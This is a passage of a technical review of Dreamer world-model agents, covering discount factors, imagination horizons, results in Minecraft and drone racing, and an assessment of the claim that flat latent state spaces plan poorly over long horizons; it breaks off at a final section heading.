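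The discount factor γ determines how far into the future rewards meaningfully affect value estimates. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), which is often called the effective horizon. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, since a reward at that distance keeps about 37% of its weight.

| Agent | γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 40 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
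| Dreamer (2019) | 0.99 | 100 steps | 67% | 0.004% |
| DreamerV2 (Atari settings) | 0.995 | 200 steps | 82% | 0.7% |
| DreamerV3 | 0.997 | 333 steps | 89% | 5% |

(The main text of the DreamerV2 paper gives γ as 0.999, but its list of settings has 0.995.)

The robot chooses its next move by comparing values, and the differences between them are tiny 1,000 steps from the tile, even though the reward still has a weight of 5% there. With γ at 0.997, the value at that distance is about 0.0496, and moving one step closer raises it by only 0.00015. An error of that size in the value function is enough to hide the right direction. Moving 15 steps closer raises the value by about 0.0023. So besides spreading values faster, a 15-step rollout makes good and bad routes about 15 times easier to tell apart than a one-step comparison would.

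Lowering the discount factor γ to 0.99 improved DreamerV2's performance on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. Hafner and colleagues suggest that this may have made value learning more stable.

Dreamer can plan beyond the 15 steps it imagines if its value function is accurate far from the reward. That accuracy depends partly on the latent state. If h and z are the same in two corners whose true values are 0.9 and 0.3, the value function has to give both the same value. That value will be about 0.6 if the corners are equally common, and further training won't separate them.

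These settings have barely changed since. *Dream to Fly* (2025), which trains DreamerV3 to fly a drone from camera images, uses 16 steps to balance computation against capturing longer-term dependencies. In November 2026, Burchi and colleagues still used 15 steps, with γ at 0.997 and λ at 0.95, in mazes where an episode can last 4,000 steps. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). It has a new and much more detailed world model but still trains its policy in imagination.

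### The 2019 horizon experiment

To test how much the value function contributes, Hafner and colleagues compared three ways of getting behaviour out of the same kind of world model, at several imagination horizons. The first was the original Dreamer. The second trained a policy in the same way but without a value function, so it counted only the rewards inside the rollout. The third was PlaNet, which has neither a policy nor a value function. The tests were simulated control tasks like those in the PlaNet paper.

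With the value function, performance depended much less on the horizon and was good even at short horizons. At a horizon of 20 steps, Dreamer beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four. The alternatives did well mainly on tasks where the right reaction is rewarded immediately, such as keeping a two-legged walker moving. They failed on tasks where the reward comes only after a series of actions, such as swinging up an acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to gain momentum first. In the paper's main results, where the maximum score is 1,000, Dreamer scored 962 on walking and PlaNet 945, while on the acrobot Dreamer scored 365 and PlaNet 3.

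The policy without a value function is the more informative comparison because it differs from Dreamer in only one component. PlaNet differs in several, and it may also have been at a disadvantage. The original PlaNet repeated each action a number of times chosen separately for each task, partly so that it had fewer steps to plan. Hafner and colleagues fixed this number at two for the comparison, which shortens the real time each plan covers on tasks where the original used more.

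The result is convincing for these tasks, but they require little memory, as did PlaNet's tests, so the experiment doesn't show how well a value function works when two places look the same.

### Searching at the moment of acting

The word "planning" has two meanings in this literature. Dreamer plans in the sense of Sutton's Dyna, using a model to improve a policy before the policy is needed. When it acts, it samples from the policy "without lookahead planning", in the words of the DreamerV3 paper. The other meaning is online planning, in which the agent uses the model to choose actions as it acts. PlaNet relies entirely on this kind.

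Hafner and colleagues' PlaNet chooses actions with a search called the cross-entropy method. The planner starts with a bell curve centred on zero for each action in a fixed-length sequence. It draws many candidate sequences from these curves, runs each one through the world model once and adds up the predicted rewards. Then it refits the curves to the best candidates and draws again. After a few rounds, totalling thousands of imagined sequences, the agent carries out the first action of the resulting plan, receives the next image and starts over with fresh curves, which helps it avoid getting stuck on an old plan.

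This kind of search cannot account for anything beyond its last step. If PlaNet plans 12 steps ahead and the white tile is 40 steps away, every candidate scores zero and the robot has no basis for choosing among them. Later planners fix this by adding a value function. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang published in 2024, also samples and refines short action sequences at every decision, but it takes some candidates from a learned policy and adds the estimated value of each sequence's final state to its score.

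MuZero, developed at DeepMind for board games and Atari, uses Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible action sequences one branch at a time. A learned policy guides which branches to try, a value function scores the states at their ends, and the search explores branches that have scored well more often. MuZero's model predicts only what the search uses, such as rewards and values, and never reconstructs images. Hafner and colleagues compared MuZero with DreamerV2 and reported that training on a game took 80 days of accelerator time for MuZero and 10 for DreamerV2. They describe tree search as effective, but complex and hard to run in parallel.

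| Agent | What it does at each decision | What covers rewards beyond its look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Refines sampled action sequences | Nothing |
| TD-MPC2 | Refines sampled action sequences, some proposed by a policy | A value function, used during the search |
| MuZero | Searches a tree of actions, guided by a policy | A value function, used during the search |
| Dreamer | Samples one action from its policy | A value function, used only in training |

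The choice between a trained policy and a search is separate from the choice of latent state. Hafner and colleagues note that MuZero's search could run on DreamerV2's model. This matters for the criticism by de Tinguy and colleagues, since Dreamer may fail in a maze because its latent state is inadequate or because its policy has not learned to use an adequate one. Running a good search on the same model would help show which explanation is right.

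### What a trained policy gains and loses

The most obvious gain is speed. To choose an action, Dreamer updates its latent state once and runs one small network, whereas PlaNet runs thousands of rollouts. This also makes training faster, since agents have to act to collect data. On the control tasks, a million environment steps took Dreamer about 3 hours and PlaNet 11. During training, the policy can also learn from far more imagined experience than a search could generate between two camera images.

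Hafner and colleagues point out in the PlaNet paper that a search may improve just by running for longer. Search also has a clear advantage when the goal changes. Suppose someone tells the robot to go to the red tile instead of the white one. Given a new reward function, a planner can use its old model immediately, provided the red tile is within reach of its search. TD-MPC2 and MuZero have this advantage only in part, because they also rely on a value function, and one trained for the white tile would give wrong estimates for anything further away. Dreamer has to retrain both its policy and its value function in imagination, because both are tied to the old goal. This takes time, but it needs no new real experience if the model already covers the building.

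An agent can avoid the problem when its goals are known in advance. If it trains on many goals and its observation includes the current one, a single policy can learn to pursue all of them. In the mazes that Burchi and colleagues use, for example, the colour of the image's border shows which object to fetch next. A policy trained this way can switch goals instantly, but it has no training for kinds of goal it never encountered.

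Burchi and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the agent keeps training during the episode. Before each episode, the agent copies its world model, policy and value function. It then updates the copy after every action, using a mixture of old recordings and what it has just seen. In a simplified two-dimensional maze with nine rooms, this raised DreamerV3's average score from 46 to 185. When they updated only the world model, the score was 48. Burchi and colleagues suggest that the updates change what the numbers in the latent state represent, so a frozen policy can no longer use them. This is a simpler explanation than the policy needing to be trained on the new maze. Continued training also gives up much of the speed. An episode of 4,000 steps took 0.31 hours, or about 0.28 seconds per action.

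## Long tasks that Dreamer agents have solved

Dreamer agents have succeeded at tasks thousands of times longer than the 15-step sequences they imagine. These successes need explaining if, as de Tinguy and colleagues argue, world models with a single level of latent state plan poorly over long stretches.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

In 2019 Hafner and colleagues tested the first Dreamer on 20 simulated control tasks, including the walking and acrobot tasks. After 5 million steps, Dreamer averaged 823 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 332 for PlaNet. D4PG, the best model-free agent in the comparison, averaged 786 after 100 million steps, so Dreamer did slightly better with a twentieth of the data. Episodes in these tasks last 1,000 steps, but keeping a walker upright means solving the same short problem repeatedly.

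DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human-level performance on a set of 55 Atari games by learning its behaviour inside a separately trained world model. It trained on 200 million frames and beat Rainbow and IQN, the best model-free agents that run on a single GPU. "Human-level" here means the level of a practised player, and DreamerV2 averaged only about a quarter of the human world record in the ablations described earlier.

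Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 scored 384 in Breakout, where every brick gives points, against 30 for a human player. In Pitfall, where treasures are far apart, DreamerV3 scored 0 and the human 6,464. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 1,852 and the human 4,753. MuZero, which searches before every move, scored 0 in both Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that never finds the first treasure has nothing to plan towards, so poor exploration may explain these failures better than poor planning.

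DreamerV3 also did well in three-dimensional environments. On 30 DeepMind Lab tasks that test spatial and temporal reasoning, it needed 100 million frames to beat two model-free agents that had trained on a billion.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft players break blocks in a randomly generated world and craft the materials into tools. Diamonds lie deep underground, and mining them requires an iron pickaxe, which players can make only after making a long series of simpler items. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) gave DreamerV3 this task without any human data, using the same settings as for more than 150 other tasks.

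An episode lasts until the player dies or 36,000 steps (30 minutes of play) have passed. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each of 12 items. The easiest are a log, planks and a stick, followed by a crafting table, cobblestone, pickaxes of wood and stone, a furnace, iron ore, an ingot smelted from the ore, an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. The agent also gets a penalty of 0.01 for every heart of health it loses and a reward of 0.01 for every heart it recovers.

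All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, but by the end of training the agents obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. These figures are compatible because a run needs only one diamond to count as successful, and 100 million steps contain nearly 2,800 episodes even if every episode runs to its full length.

Dreamer's average return was 9.1, about what an agent earns by getting as far as the furnace. The model-free agents IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1, and none found a diamond. They received the same 12 rewards as Dreamer, so the rewards alone can't explain Dreamer's success.

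Hafner and colleagues made the game easier in two ways. A single action crafts an item, whereas a human player moves items around a menu with the mouse. Blocks also break within a few steps. In the normal game, the player may have to hold down the mouse button for 400 steps to break a block of wood. An untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would hold it down that long with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

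### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 attempts the same task without these two aids. It uses ordinary mouse and keyboard actions and learns entirely from recordings of people playing. Hafner and colleagues replaced the RSSM with two transformers, networks that draw on many earlier inputs directly, so they don't need to pass a single memory vector from step to step.

The first transformer, the tokenizer, compresses each frame of 640 by 360 pixels into 8,192 numbers, about 1/84 as many as in the image. It learns by reconstructing frames with a random share of each one hidden, up to 90%. The second, the dynamics model, takes the compressed frames and actions from the last 192 steps and generates the next compressed frame, starting from random noise and removing it in four passes. Similar video models typically need 64 or more. Dreamer 4 can use four because it also trains its model to reproduce the result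 of two small passes in one larger one. At each pass the model predicts the clean frame. Hafner and colleagues found that the more usual target, the direction from noise to data, lets small errors build up over long videos.

The model generates 21 frames per second on one GPU, just above the game's rate of 20. Like DreamerV3, it is still flat, with a single latent space and a single fixed time step.

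Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded from hired players.
2. The agent learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore. Event logs in the recordings show when a player completed one of them.
3. The policy improves through reinforcement learning inside the world model, with λ-returns as before and a penalty for straying too far from the imitated policy.

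In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Hafner explained that earlier Dreamer agents kept collecting new data from the real environment, which filled gaps in the world model. Dreamer 4 doesn't collect new data, so any gaps left by its recordings remain in the model.

Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of up to 60 minutes. The table compares it with two policies that went through only the first two phases. These policies imitate human players and have not learned from imagined futures. One of them, like Dreamer 4, receives prompts that specify its next small task.

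| Item | Imitation without prompts | Imitation with prompts | Dreamer 4 | Dreamer 4's average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.9 |
| Planks | 91.6% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 2.0 |
| Stick | 90.1% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 2.9 |
| Crafting table | 90.6% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 4.4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 5.0 |
| Cobblestone | 77.4% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 5.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 6.7 |
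| Iron ore | 22.0% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 9.9 |
| Furnace | 28.0% | 51.1% | 58.1% | 11.0 |
| Iron ingot | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% | 12.4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% | 13.3 |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 20.7 |

(The times count only the episodes in which the agent obtained the item.)

Imagination training makes little difference to the success rate for early items but raises the rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. The agent obtained a diamond in seven of 1,000 episodes. This result isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because the controls, episode lengths and training data all differ.

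The prompts matter even more than imagination training. They come from a fixed list of 25 entries that Hafner and colleagues wrote in advance, starting with "mine 10 logs" and "craft 20 planks" and ending with "mine diamonds". The imitation policy made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with the list and 0.1% without it. Some of this difference must arise because a policy without prompts has no stated goal and does what players tended to do. But the list also provides a higher level of planning, because it divides an hour of play into ordered subgoals. The diamonds are therefore weak evidence that a flat agent can plan that far ahead by itself.

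Dreamer 4 has a short memory of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, though this is about six times as long as that of earlier Minecraft world models. Hafner and colleagues write that the model is "far from a full clone of the game", mainly because of its short memory and unreliable predictions of the inventory. Their suggestions for future work include adding long-term memory and automatically finding goals that break up long tasks.

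Another drawback, according to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*, is that the new world model is slower to sample from than its predecessors. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (October 2026) describes a possible remedy called Horizon Imagination, which generates several future frames in parallel and so makes longer imagined rollouts practical. That review still uses Dreamer 4 as its example of a Minecraft agent trained in imagination.

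Other work in 2026 has been smaller in scale. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) points out that Dreamer follows only one sampled latent state in each imagined trajectory. Its modified agent scored 4.5% higher than the standard one on a simple game of tag. The technology site Noqta (2026) reports that in July a small team released OpenDreamer, an open reproduction of Dreamer 4 that includes the full training pipeline.

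### A racing drone

Dreamer also works on physical robots. In an early project, Wu and colleagues used it to teach a robot to walk with an hour of real-world practice and no simulator. In *Dream to Fly*, a DreamerV3 agent flew a real drone at up to 9 metres per second, although its images were rendered from the drone's tracked position rather than captured by an onboard camera.

In *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), a drone built at Delft University of Technology flies through a series of gates using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. A separate network turns each camera image into a black-and-white mask of the gates. A modified DreamerV3 then takes the mask and sends commands directly to the four motors, 90 times per second. The agent trained entirely in simulation, where its decoder learned to predict the drone's true position, speed and physical properties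 instead of reconstructing the image.

The drone completed all 75 laps on three small courses, flying at up to 13 metres per second. This total excludes one flight that Verraest and colleagues had to abort. On a larger course, it completed five of six flights, at up to 21 metres per second. The one crash involved a second drone, whose camera was mounted at an angle outside the range used in training.

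A five-lap flight takes about 17 seconds, or 1,500 steps, while the agent's imagined futures last 16 steps, or 0.18 seconds. Such short futures can be enough because the agent earns reward at every step in proportion to how much closer it has moved to the next gate, with a bonus for passing through. It can therefore find out whether it is flying in the right direction before it reaches a gate.

The courses also contain places that look identical but require different manoeuvres. Verraest and colleagues dealt with this by giving the agent a flight plan with the positions of the next three gates. The plan moves on to the next gate when the position decoded from the latent state shows that the drone has passed one. The latent state therefore has to keep track of the drone's position, and in simulation its estimates were typically within 10 to 15 centimetres. But the agent receives the map and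 the route from outside. In the aborted flight, a small error in the estimated position kept the plan from moving on.

The drone's latent state can also retain facts that no single image contains. It estimates the motors' top speed within the first second or so of flight, and when a failing battery reduced that speed by 30%, the drone adjusted its path and finished all five laps. Estimates of some other properties drifted during simulated flights of 2,000 steps. Verraest and colleagues trained the world model on sequences of up to 256 steps, four times DreamerV3's usual length. They take the drift as a sign that what the model learned doesn't always carry over to longer flights.

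### Long episodes and long plans

A long episode may require only short plans. Suppose the robot has to cross a hundred rooms to reach the white tile. If it gets a small reward at each correct doorway, and every room has a number on the wall, it only has to learn how to cross each room. The episode may last 1,000 steps, but each decision depends only on what lies within about ten steps. Without the doorway rewards and the numbers, the first turn could determine whether the robot ever reaches the tile, and nothing nearby would indicate which way to go.

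In Minecraft, the agent chops down the first tree because a log earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.997, a diamond 24,000 steps away adds only about 10⁻³¹ to the value of chopping down that tree, so the diamond can't be the reason. The agent needs logs for almost everything that follows, so collecting the nearest reward is also the right start for the whole task.

The task also requires little memory. DreamerV3's input includes the most of each item it has held at once during the episode, so it doesn't have to remember which milestones it has reached. It also rarely has to return to a particular place, since wood and stone are common. Dreamer 4's prompts have the agent build a new crafting table three times, so it never needs to go back to an old one.

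Much of the task doesn't require a world model. IMPALA, which has none, had an average return of 7.1, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3. The imitation policy with prompts made a stone pickaxe in 89.4% of episodes, about the same rate as Dreamer 4. A reactive policy, which responds to the present situation without considering distant consequences, can evidently get through thousands of steps if the situation makes the next move clear.

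These results show that an agent with a flat latent space can complete long tasks. Such an agent may still fail when rewards are far apart and its current view doesn't reveal where it is. Memory Maze, a navigation benchmark, tests the second condition much more directly.

The last stage, from iron pickaxe to diamond, comes closest to testing how well the agent plans. Up to the iron pickaxe, at least two-thirds of the Dreamer 4 episodes that reached one item in the table also reached the next. Only 2.4% of those with an iron pickaxe went on to find a diamond. The last stage is also the longest gap between milestones, at about seven minutes or 9,000 steps. But diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, so this stage would be hard even for an agent that planned well.

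## What a flat latent state space is, and the argument against it

Daria de Tinguy and colleagues at Ghent University and the company Verses AI criticize Dreamer in a single sentence in the introduction to their 2023 paper. They write that Dreamer and a mapping system called G-SLAM capture the world in a "flat latent state space", and that such models "struggle with long-term planning, especially in aliased environments". They don't define "flat", and they cite the DreamerV2 paper, although their own experiments use DreamerV3.

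In a follow-up paper, *Spatial and Temporal Hierarchy for Autonomous Navigation Using Active Inference* (*Entropy*, 2024), de Tinguy, Van de Maele and colleagues give fuller reasons for objecting to models that capture the environment "in a single state or layer". They argue that such models lack abstraction and so often confuse places that look identical. These models also have short memories, and their planning horizon has to stay short because a longer search would be intractable. They tend to adapt badly to unexpected changes and may need more computation as the environment grows.

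G-SLAM is an odd example of a flat model, because de Tinguy and colleagues describe it in the follow-up as a two-level hierarchy, with one level for single steps and a coarser one for locations. That leaves Dreamer as the only clear example.

### Three senses of "flat"

A model can be flat in time, meaning each of its predictions covers the same short stretch, such as one action. It can be flat in its representation, with a single latent space for everything from the tile in front of the robot to the layout of the building. It can also lack a separate stored map, so whatever it retains about places out of sight must fit into its current state.

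Dreamer is flat in all three senses. Its h and z are two parts of one state, and the model updates both at every step, so they don't count as levels.

A model can be flat in some of these senses and not in others. *LatentSLAM* (Çatal et al., 2021) describes a mapping system for a real robot. The system's recurrent model compresses each camera image into a single latent state of 32 numbers and predicts one step at a time, much as PlaNet does, but the system also attaches these states to the nodes of a stored map. A model could also predict ten steps ahead at once within a single latent space, and some experiments with hierarchical planners vary the time step and the latent space separately.

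| Model | Time scales | Learned latent spaces | Stored map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | One | One | No |
| Çatal and colleagues, camera only | One | One | Yes |
| De Tinguy and colleagues | Three | Two | Yes |

A flat state can be large. DreamerV3's h has thousands of units by default, while each of the two learned levels in de Tinguy and colleagues' model has a latent state of only 32 numbers.

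Flatness is also different from short memory, though the *Entropy* paper lists them together. Longer training sequences might improve Dreamer's memory without adding levels, and a model with several levels can still have a short memory.

A flat state can still have object structure. Dreamer's state has no separate parts for the robot, the door and the white tile, but a model could give each of them its own vector and still be flat, predicting one step at a time without a map.

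### The argument, premise by premise

The two papers don't set the argument out formally, but it comes down to four premises:

1. To reach a distant goal, an agent with a flat model has to predict many small steps.
2. Over many steps, the predictions go wrong or the possible action sequences become too numerous to search.
3. Places that look alike merge in the latent state, so the agent can't tell which one it is in.
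4. A model with several levels avoids these problems.

If all four are true, the criticism holds, and adding levels to a flat model should improve its planning.

PlaNet clearly needs many small predictions, but it is less clear that Dreamer does, because Dreamer has a value function. To extend the argument to Dreamer, we would need evidence that its value function becomes unreliable far from the goal. One way to test this is to give the agent its true position and a floor plan, so that memory can't be the problem, and measure how success falls as the goal moves further away.

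Prediction error and search need separate tests. To measure prediction error, an experimenter can have a trained Dreamer model imagine a route that the robot has already driven and compare the two step by step. To test the search, the experimenter can replace the learned model with a perfect simulator and see whether the planner still fails, which would rule out bad predictions as the cause.

Whether look-alike places merge in the latent state depends on what h and z contain. If a robot reaches two identical purple rooms by different routes, its images are the same in both, but h also depends on earlier images and actions, so the two latent states can differ. A small network trained to identify the room from the latent state would show whether they do. If it can't distinguish the rooms, the information has been lost, but the reason might be short training sequences rather than the lack of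 levels.

The premise that levels help requires the most careful comparison. Two agents should have the same perception, memory, training data and way of exploring, but only one should have the upper levels. Because hierarchical models often include a map, the comparison also requires a third agent with a map but no upper levels.

### Active inference

De Tinguy and colleagues' own model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that living things perceive and act to minimize surprise. The agent has a model of how hidden causes produce its observations. It perceives by adjusting its beliefs about these causes to minimize variational free energy, which is low when the beliefs explain the observations well and stay close to what the model predicted. In practice, this gives the lowest level of the model almost the same loss as PlaNet's, but without reward prediction.

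To act, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy, G. For a plan π (a sequence of actions), this is

G(π) = Σ ( E[ ln Q(s | π) − ln Q(s | o, π) ] − E[ ln P(o) ] )

The sum runs over future steps, with s as the state and o as the observation at each step. Q(s | π) is the agent's belief about the state before the observation, and Q(s | o, π) is its belief afterwards. The more the agent expects to learn, the lower the first term. P(o) encodes preferences, so someone who wants the robot to look for a white tile gives white tiles a high P(o). The agent favours plans with a low G.

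Suppose one plan leads through a door into a room that is equally likely to be green or purple, while another stays in a room the robot already knows. Seeing the new room's colour would provide ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information. If neither plan is likely to reveal a white tile, G is 0.69 lower for the plan through the door, and the robot explores. If the robot remembers a white tile in its current room, the preference term can outweigh the information, and the robot stays. The agent therefore needs no reward during training, and a user can change its goal by changing P(o).

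*Planning and navigation as active inference* (Kaplan and Friston, 2018) had already used this approach in a simulated maze, where the agent's preferences changed with context and so provided subgoals. De Tinguy and colleagues cite the paper in their case against one-level models. It illustrates how subgoals can help, but it doesn't measure what a model like Dreamer can predict.

### The three levels

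The lowest level, the egocentric model, works one action at a time. Its recurrent network predicts the next image and whether the agent will bump into a wall, and the agent cuts short any plan that ends in a collision. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the agent considers only L-shaped paths to the tiles around it. This shortcut makes longer searches feasible, but a flat planner on the same grid could use it too.

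The middle level, the allocentric model, describes one room. It combines several images, each paired with the position the agent saw it from, into one vector. From this vector it can predict the view from any other position in the room. The method comes from *Neural scene representation and rendering* (Eslami, Rezende and colleagues, 2018). In rooms of a familiar size, the vector becomes stable after about three observations. In rooms eight tiles wide, one tile wider than any in training, it takes about five. When the predicted image differs too much from the real one, the model discards the vector and starts a new one, on the assumption that the agent has entered a different room.

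The top level, the cognitive map, is a graph. Each node stores a room's vector and estimated position, and each edge links two rooms the agent has moved between. If the white tile is in a remembered room, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds a route through the graph, and the way into the next room becomes a subgoal for the lower levels. A trip through four doorways takes four steps at this level, however many tiles the agent has to cross.

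The agent estimates its position by adding up its own moves and turns. It does this with a continuous attractor network, a grid of units in which the most active unit marks the most likely position and heading. When the agent enters a room that matches a stored one, the system also compares the agent's estimated position with the stored room's position. If they are too far apart, it creates a new node, so two identical purple rooms at opposite ends of the building get separate nodes. When several rooms could explain the images, the agent keeps all of them as hypotheses and chooses moves that should help tell them apart.

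De Tinguy and colleagues showed this in a maze of four similar rooms, some of which differed by only one white tile. Over 142 steps, the agent went round clockwise and then back anticlockwise, entering the rooms through different doors. It recognised all four rooms on the way back.

The position estimate does most of this work, and it is built in, not learned. It is also unusually easy to get right in these mazes, because every successful forward move covers exactly one tile. Dreamer receives the same actions but has to learn for itself how to add them up. (Clone-structured graphs, which de Tinguy and colleagues also mention, are another way to separate identical places.)

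Çatal and colleagues tried a similar combination of map and position tracking on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory with several similar-looking aisles between shelves. With only a camera, the system still confused similar places on a 30-minute drive. With radar added, it could tell the aisles apart but not their ends, where the robot faced a white wall at the same distance each time. A stored map therefore reduces confusion between similar places but does not eliminate it, at least when the position estimate is imperfect.

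### The maze test

De Tinguy and colleagues trained all the learning agents on mazes of nine rooms, using 100 mazes for each room width from four to seven tiles. They then tested them in new mazes of 9, 12, 16 and 20 rooms, with more than 30 runs per size. The agents had a top-down view of seven by seven tiles, but couldn't see through walls or closed doors. They weren't given their starting position or the location of the white tile. A run counted as a success if the agent moved onto the white tile within a step limit that depended on maze size.

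The comparison included DreamerV3 and four other reinforcement learning agents. De Tinguy and colleagues describe C-BET as combining model-based planning with uncertainty estimates. Random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent for reaching new states, "Curiosity" rewards it for gaining information, and count-based exploration steers it towards places it has rarely visited. An "oracle" with access to the whole layout provided the shortest route.

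In a separate exploration test, an agent succeeded if it saw at least 90% of the maze. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest mazes.

| Agent | Input | Reached the white tile | Explored 9 rooms | Explored 20 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Full layout | 100% | – | – |
| Three-level model | Pixels | 89% | 93% | 81% |
| C-BET | Encoded tiles | 86% | 81% | 74% |
| RND | Encoded tiles | 81% | 16% | 7% |
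| Curiosity | Encoded tiles | 79% | 32% | 23% |
| Three-level model with an earlier map | Pixels | 76% | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | Pixels | 72% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Count-based | Encoded tiles | 31% | 13% | 3% |

With a little over 120 runs per agent, the three-point difference between the three-level model and C-BET could easily be due to chance. The 17-point difference from DreamerV3 is too large for that, unless DreamerV3 had an unlucky training run.

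De Tinguy and colleagues attribute DreamerV3's result to over-fitting. They write that it adapted badly to room layouts and tile positions it had not seen in training. This is plausible, but it doesn't support their claim about flat latent states, because an agent that had memorized its training mazes would fail in new ones even if it could predict and plan perfectly in the old ones. Success rates in the training mazes would help show whether over-fitting or the flat latent state caused the failures, but all the navigation tests used new mazes.

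Levels might still have helped indirectly. The 400 training mazes contain up to 3,600 rooms, so a model that learns individual rooms has many more examples than an agent that learns whole mazes. The search through the map involves no training, so it can't overfit. If this explains the difference, hierarchy helps by letting the agent reuse what it knows about rooms, which is a different advantage from planning further ahead.

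The test also used a non-standard version of DreamerV3. De Tinguy and colleagues changed its settings to an "exploring" behaviour for the task and a "greedy" one for exploration. They explain in the 2023 paper that the original configuration was over-fitting, and in a later version of the paper that it was underperforming. It is hard to know how well another configuration would have done.

C-BET's 86% counts against the claim that levels are needed, because C-BET has no hierarchy of rooms and places. But the comparison is slightly unfair to DreamerV3 and the three-level model, the only agents here that have to work from images, which are 56 by 56 pixels. C-BET, RND, Curiosity and the count-based agent receive a code for each tile's type, so they don't have to learn what a white tile looks like. C-BET's result therefore shows that an agent can do well in these mazes without the three levels,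 but not that a flat world model could do so from pixels.

De Tinguy and colleagues left DreamerV3 out of the exploration test because it depends on seeing the white tile to get reward. They note that including it would have required special training or a maze without the tile. The omission matters because the main test also largely measures exploration. No agent except the oracle knows at the start where the tile is, so poor exploration could explain a failure in the main test, as it could in Montezuma's Revenge.

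The run with an earlier map comes much closer to testing long-term planning. After the three-level agent had explored the maze, De Tinguy and colleagues moved it back to its starting point with its map intact and told it to find the white tile. It succeeded in 76% of runs, compared with 89% when it started with no map. Its successful runs were often quick. In nine-room mazes, 80% of them took less than three times as many steps as the oracle.

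The agent failed for several reasons. Some maps were imprecise, and it pursued the wrong target in about 35% of cases, compared with 29% without a map. Sometimes it failed to recognise a room and added a duplicate to the map, without the right connections to its neighbours. It also used only routes it already knew, so it missed shortcuts. Using a map and several levels therefore introduces new errors, which can outweigh the map's benefits. No other agent was tested this way, so there is no flat model to compare it with.

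The follow-up also presents low memory use as an advantage of the three-level model, which needed at most 1 GB in the largest mazes, compared with 28 GB for DreamerV3. De Tinguy and colleagues attribute the growth in the other agents' memory use to buffers that fill up as the agent moves. But a trained Dreamer agent can choose its actions from h and z alone, which stay the same size in any maze, so the 28 GB comes from the software they ran and not from the flat latent state.

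The biggest gap is the lack of an ablation. Besides having levels, the three-level model differs from DreamerV3 in its map, built-in position tracking, room descriptions, drive to gain information and restricted search. Any of these could account for the 17 points. Removing the top level, or giving DreamerV3 the estimated position, would have been more informative than adding another exploration method. In *Home Run*, an earlier paper on a two-level model, de Tinguy, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) planned to compare "shallow versus deep" models. The two later papers instead compare the full three-level model with other agents.

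### Imagining the next room

Both papers also include a figure showing what each level predicts along a route to a room the agent has already visited. The cognitive map predicts the next room almost correctly. The allocentric model retains the current room but can't predict the one beyond it. The egocentric model starts to lose the layout at the second step, and after a few turns without new images, its predictions no longer show the passage in front of the agent. De Tinguy and colleagues contrast their full model with recurrent state-space models, which they say commonly struggle to predict across rooms.

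The model that fails in the figure is the lowest level of the paper's own model. It resembles an RSSM in structure and loss, but it is much smaller than DreamerV3 and was trained on sequences of 20 steps instead of 64. Its failure shows that a recurrent model of this kind can lose track of a room within a few steps. The figure contains no predictions from Dreamer, so it doesn't show how quickly Dreamer would do the same.

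*Home Run* has more detailed measurements, again for the group's own model. After exploring a four-room maze, an agent had to return to its starting point. It could retrace its steps or imagine a shortcut through a door it had never used. At distances of five or six steps, it nearly always judged correctly whether the shortcut was open. At seven steps, it missed some open doors and took 11.5 steps on average when seven would have been enough. Even at five steps, a single imagined trajectory put the door in the wrong place about a third of the time, and the agent compensated by averaging over three.

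De Tinguy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Predicting the view after a quarter turn requires memory of the room, and an open door differs from a closed one by so few pixels that confusing them barely changes the image loss. Neither reason has much to do with levels. At nine steps, the agent also couldn't see any of the wall between the two rooms, and it imagined an open door about 27% of the time. No model could have inferred from the available images whether the door was open, so this failure comes from missing information rather than from errors that built up over nine predictions.

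De Tinguy and colleagues cite two other works for their general statement about recurrent state-space models. They cite one of these, *LatentSLAM* by Çatal and colleagues, as evidence that the models struggle to look far ahead. But Çatal and colleagues used only the corrected states to build their maps. They never ran the model forward without images, so they did not measure how far ahead it can predict.

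The other is the paper by Eslami and colleagues, cited as evidence that these models fail across room boundaries. That paper tests a different kind of network, which combines images from known viewpoints and has no model of how actions change the world. The network did well in mazes of several rooms. After about five observations, its predictions had almost no uncertainty, and a second network could draw the maze from above using the same representation. A single learned representation, with no levels and no separate map, can evidently hold the layout of several rooms. However, the network received the camera's exact position and direction with every image, an advantage that Dreamer lacks.

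## Why looking further ahead gets harder

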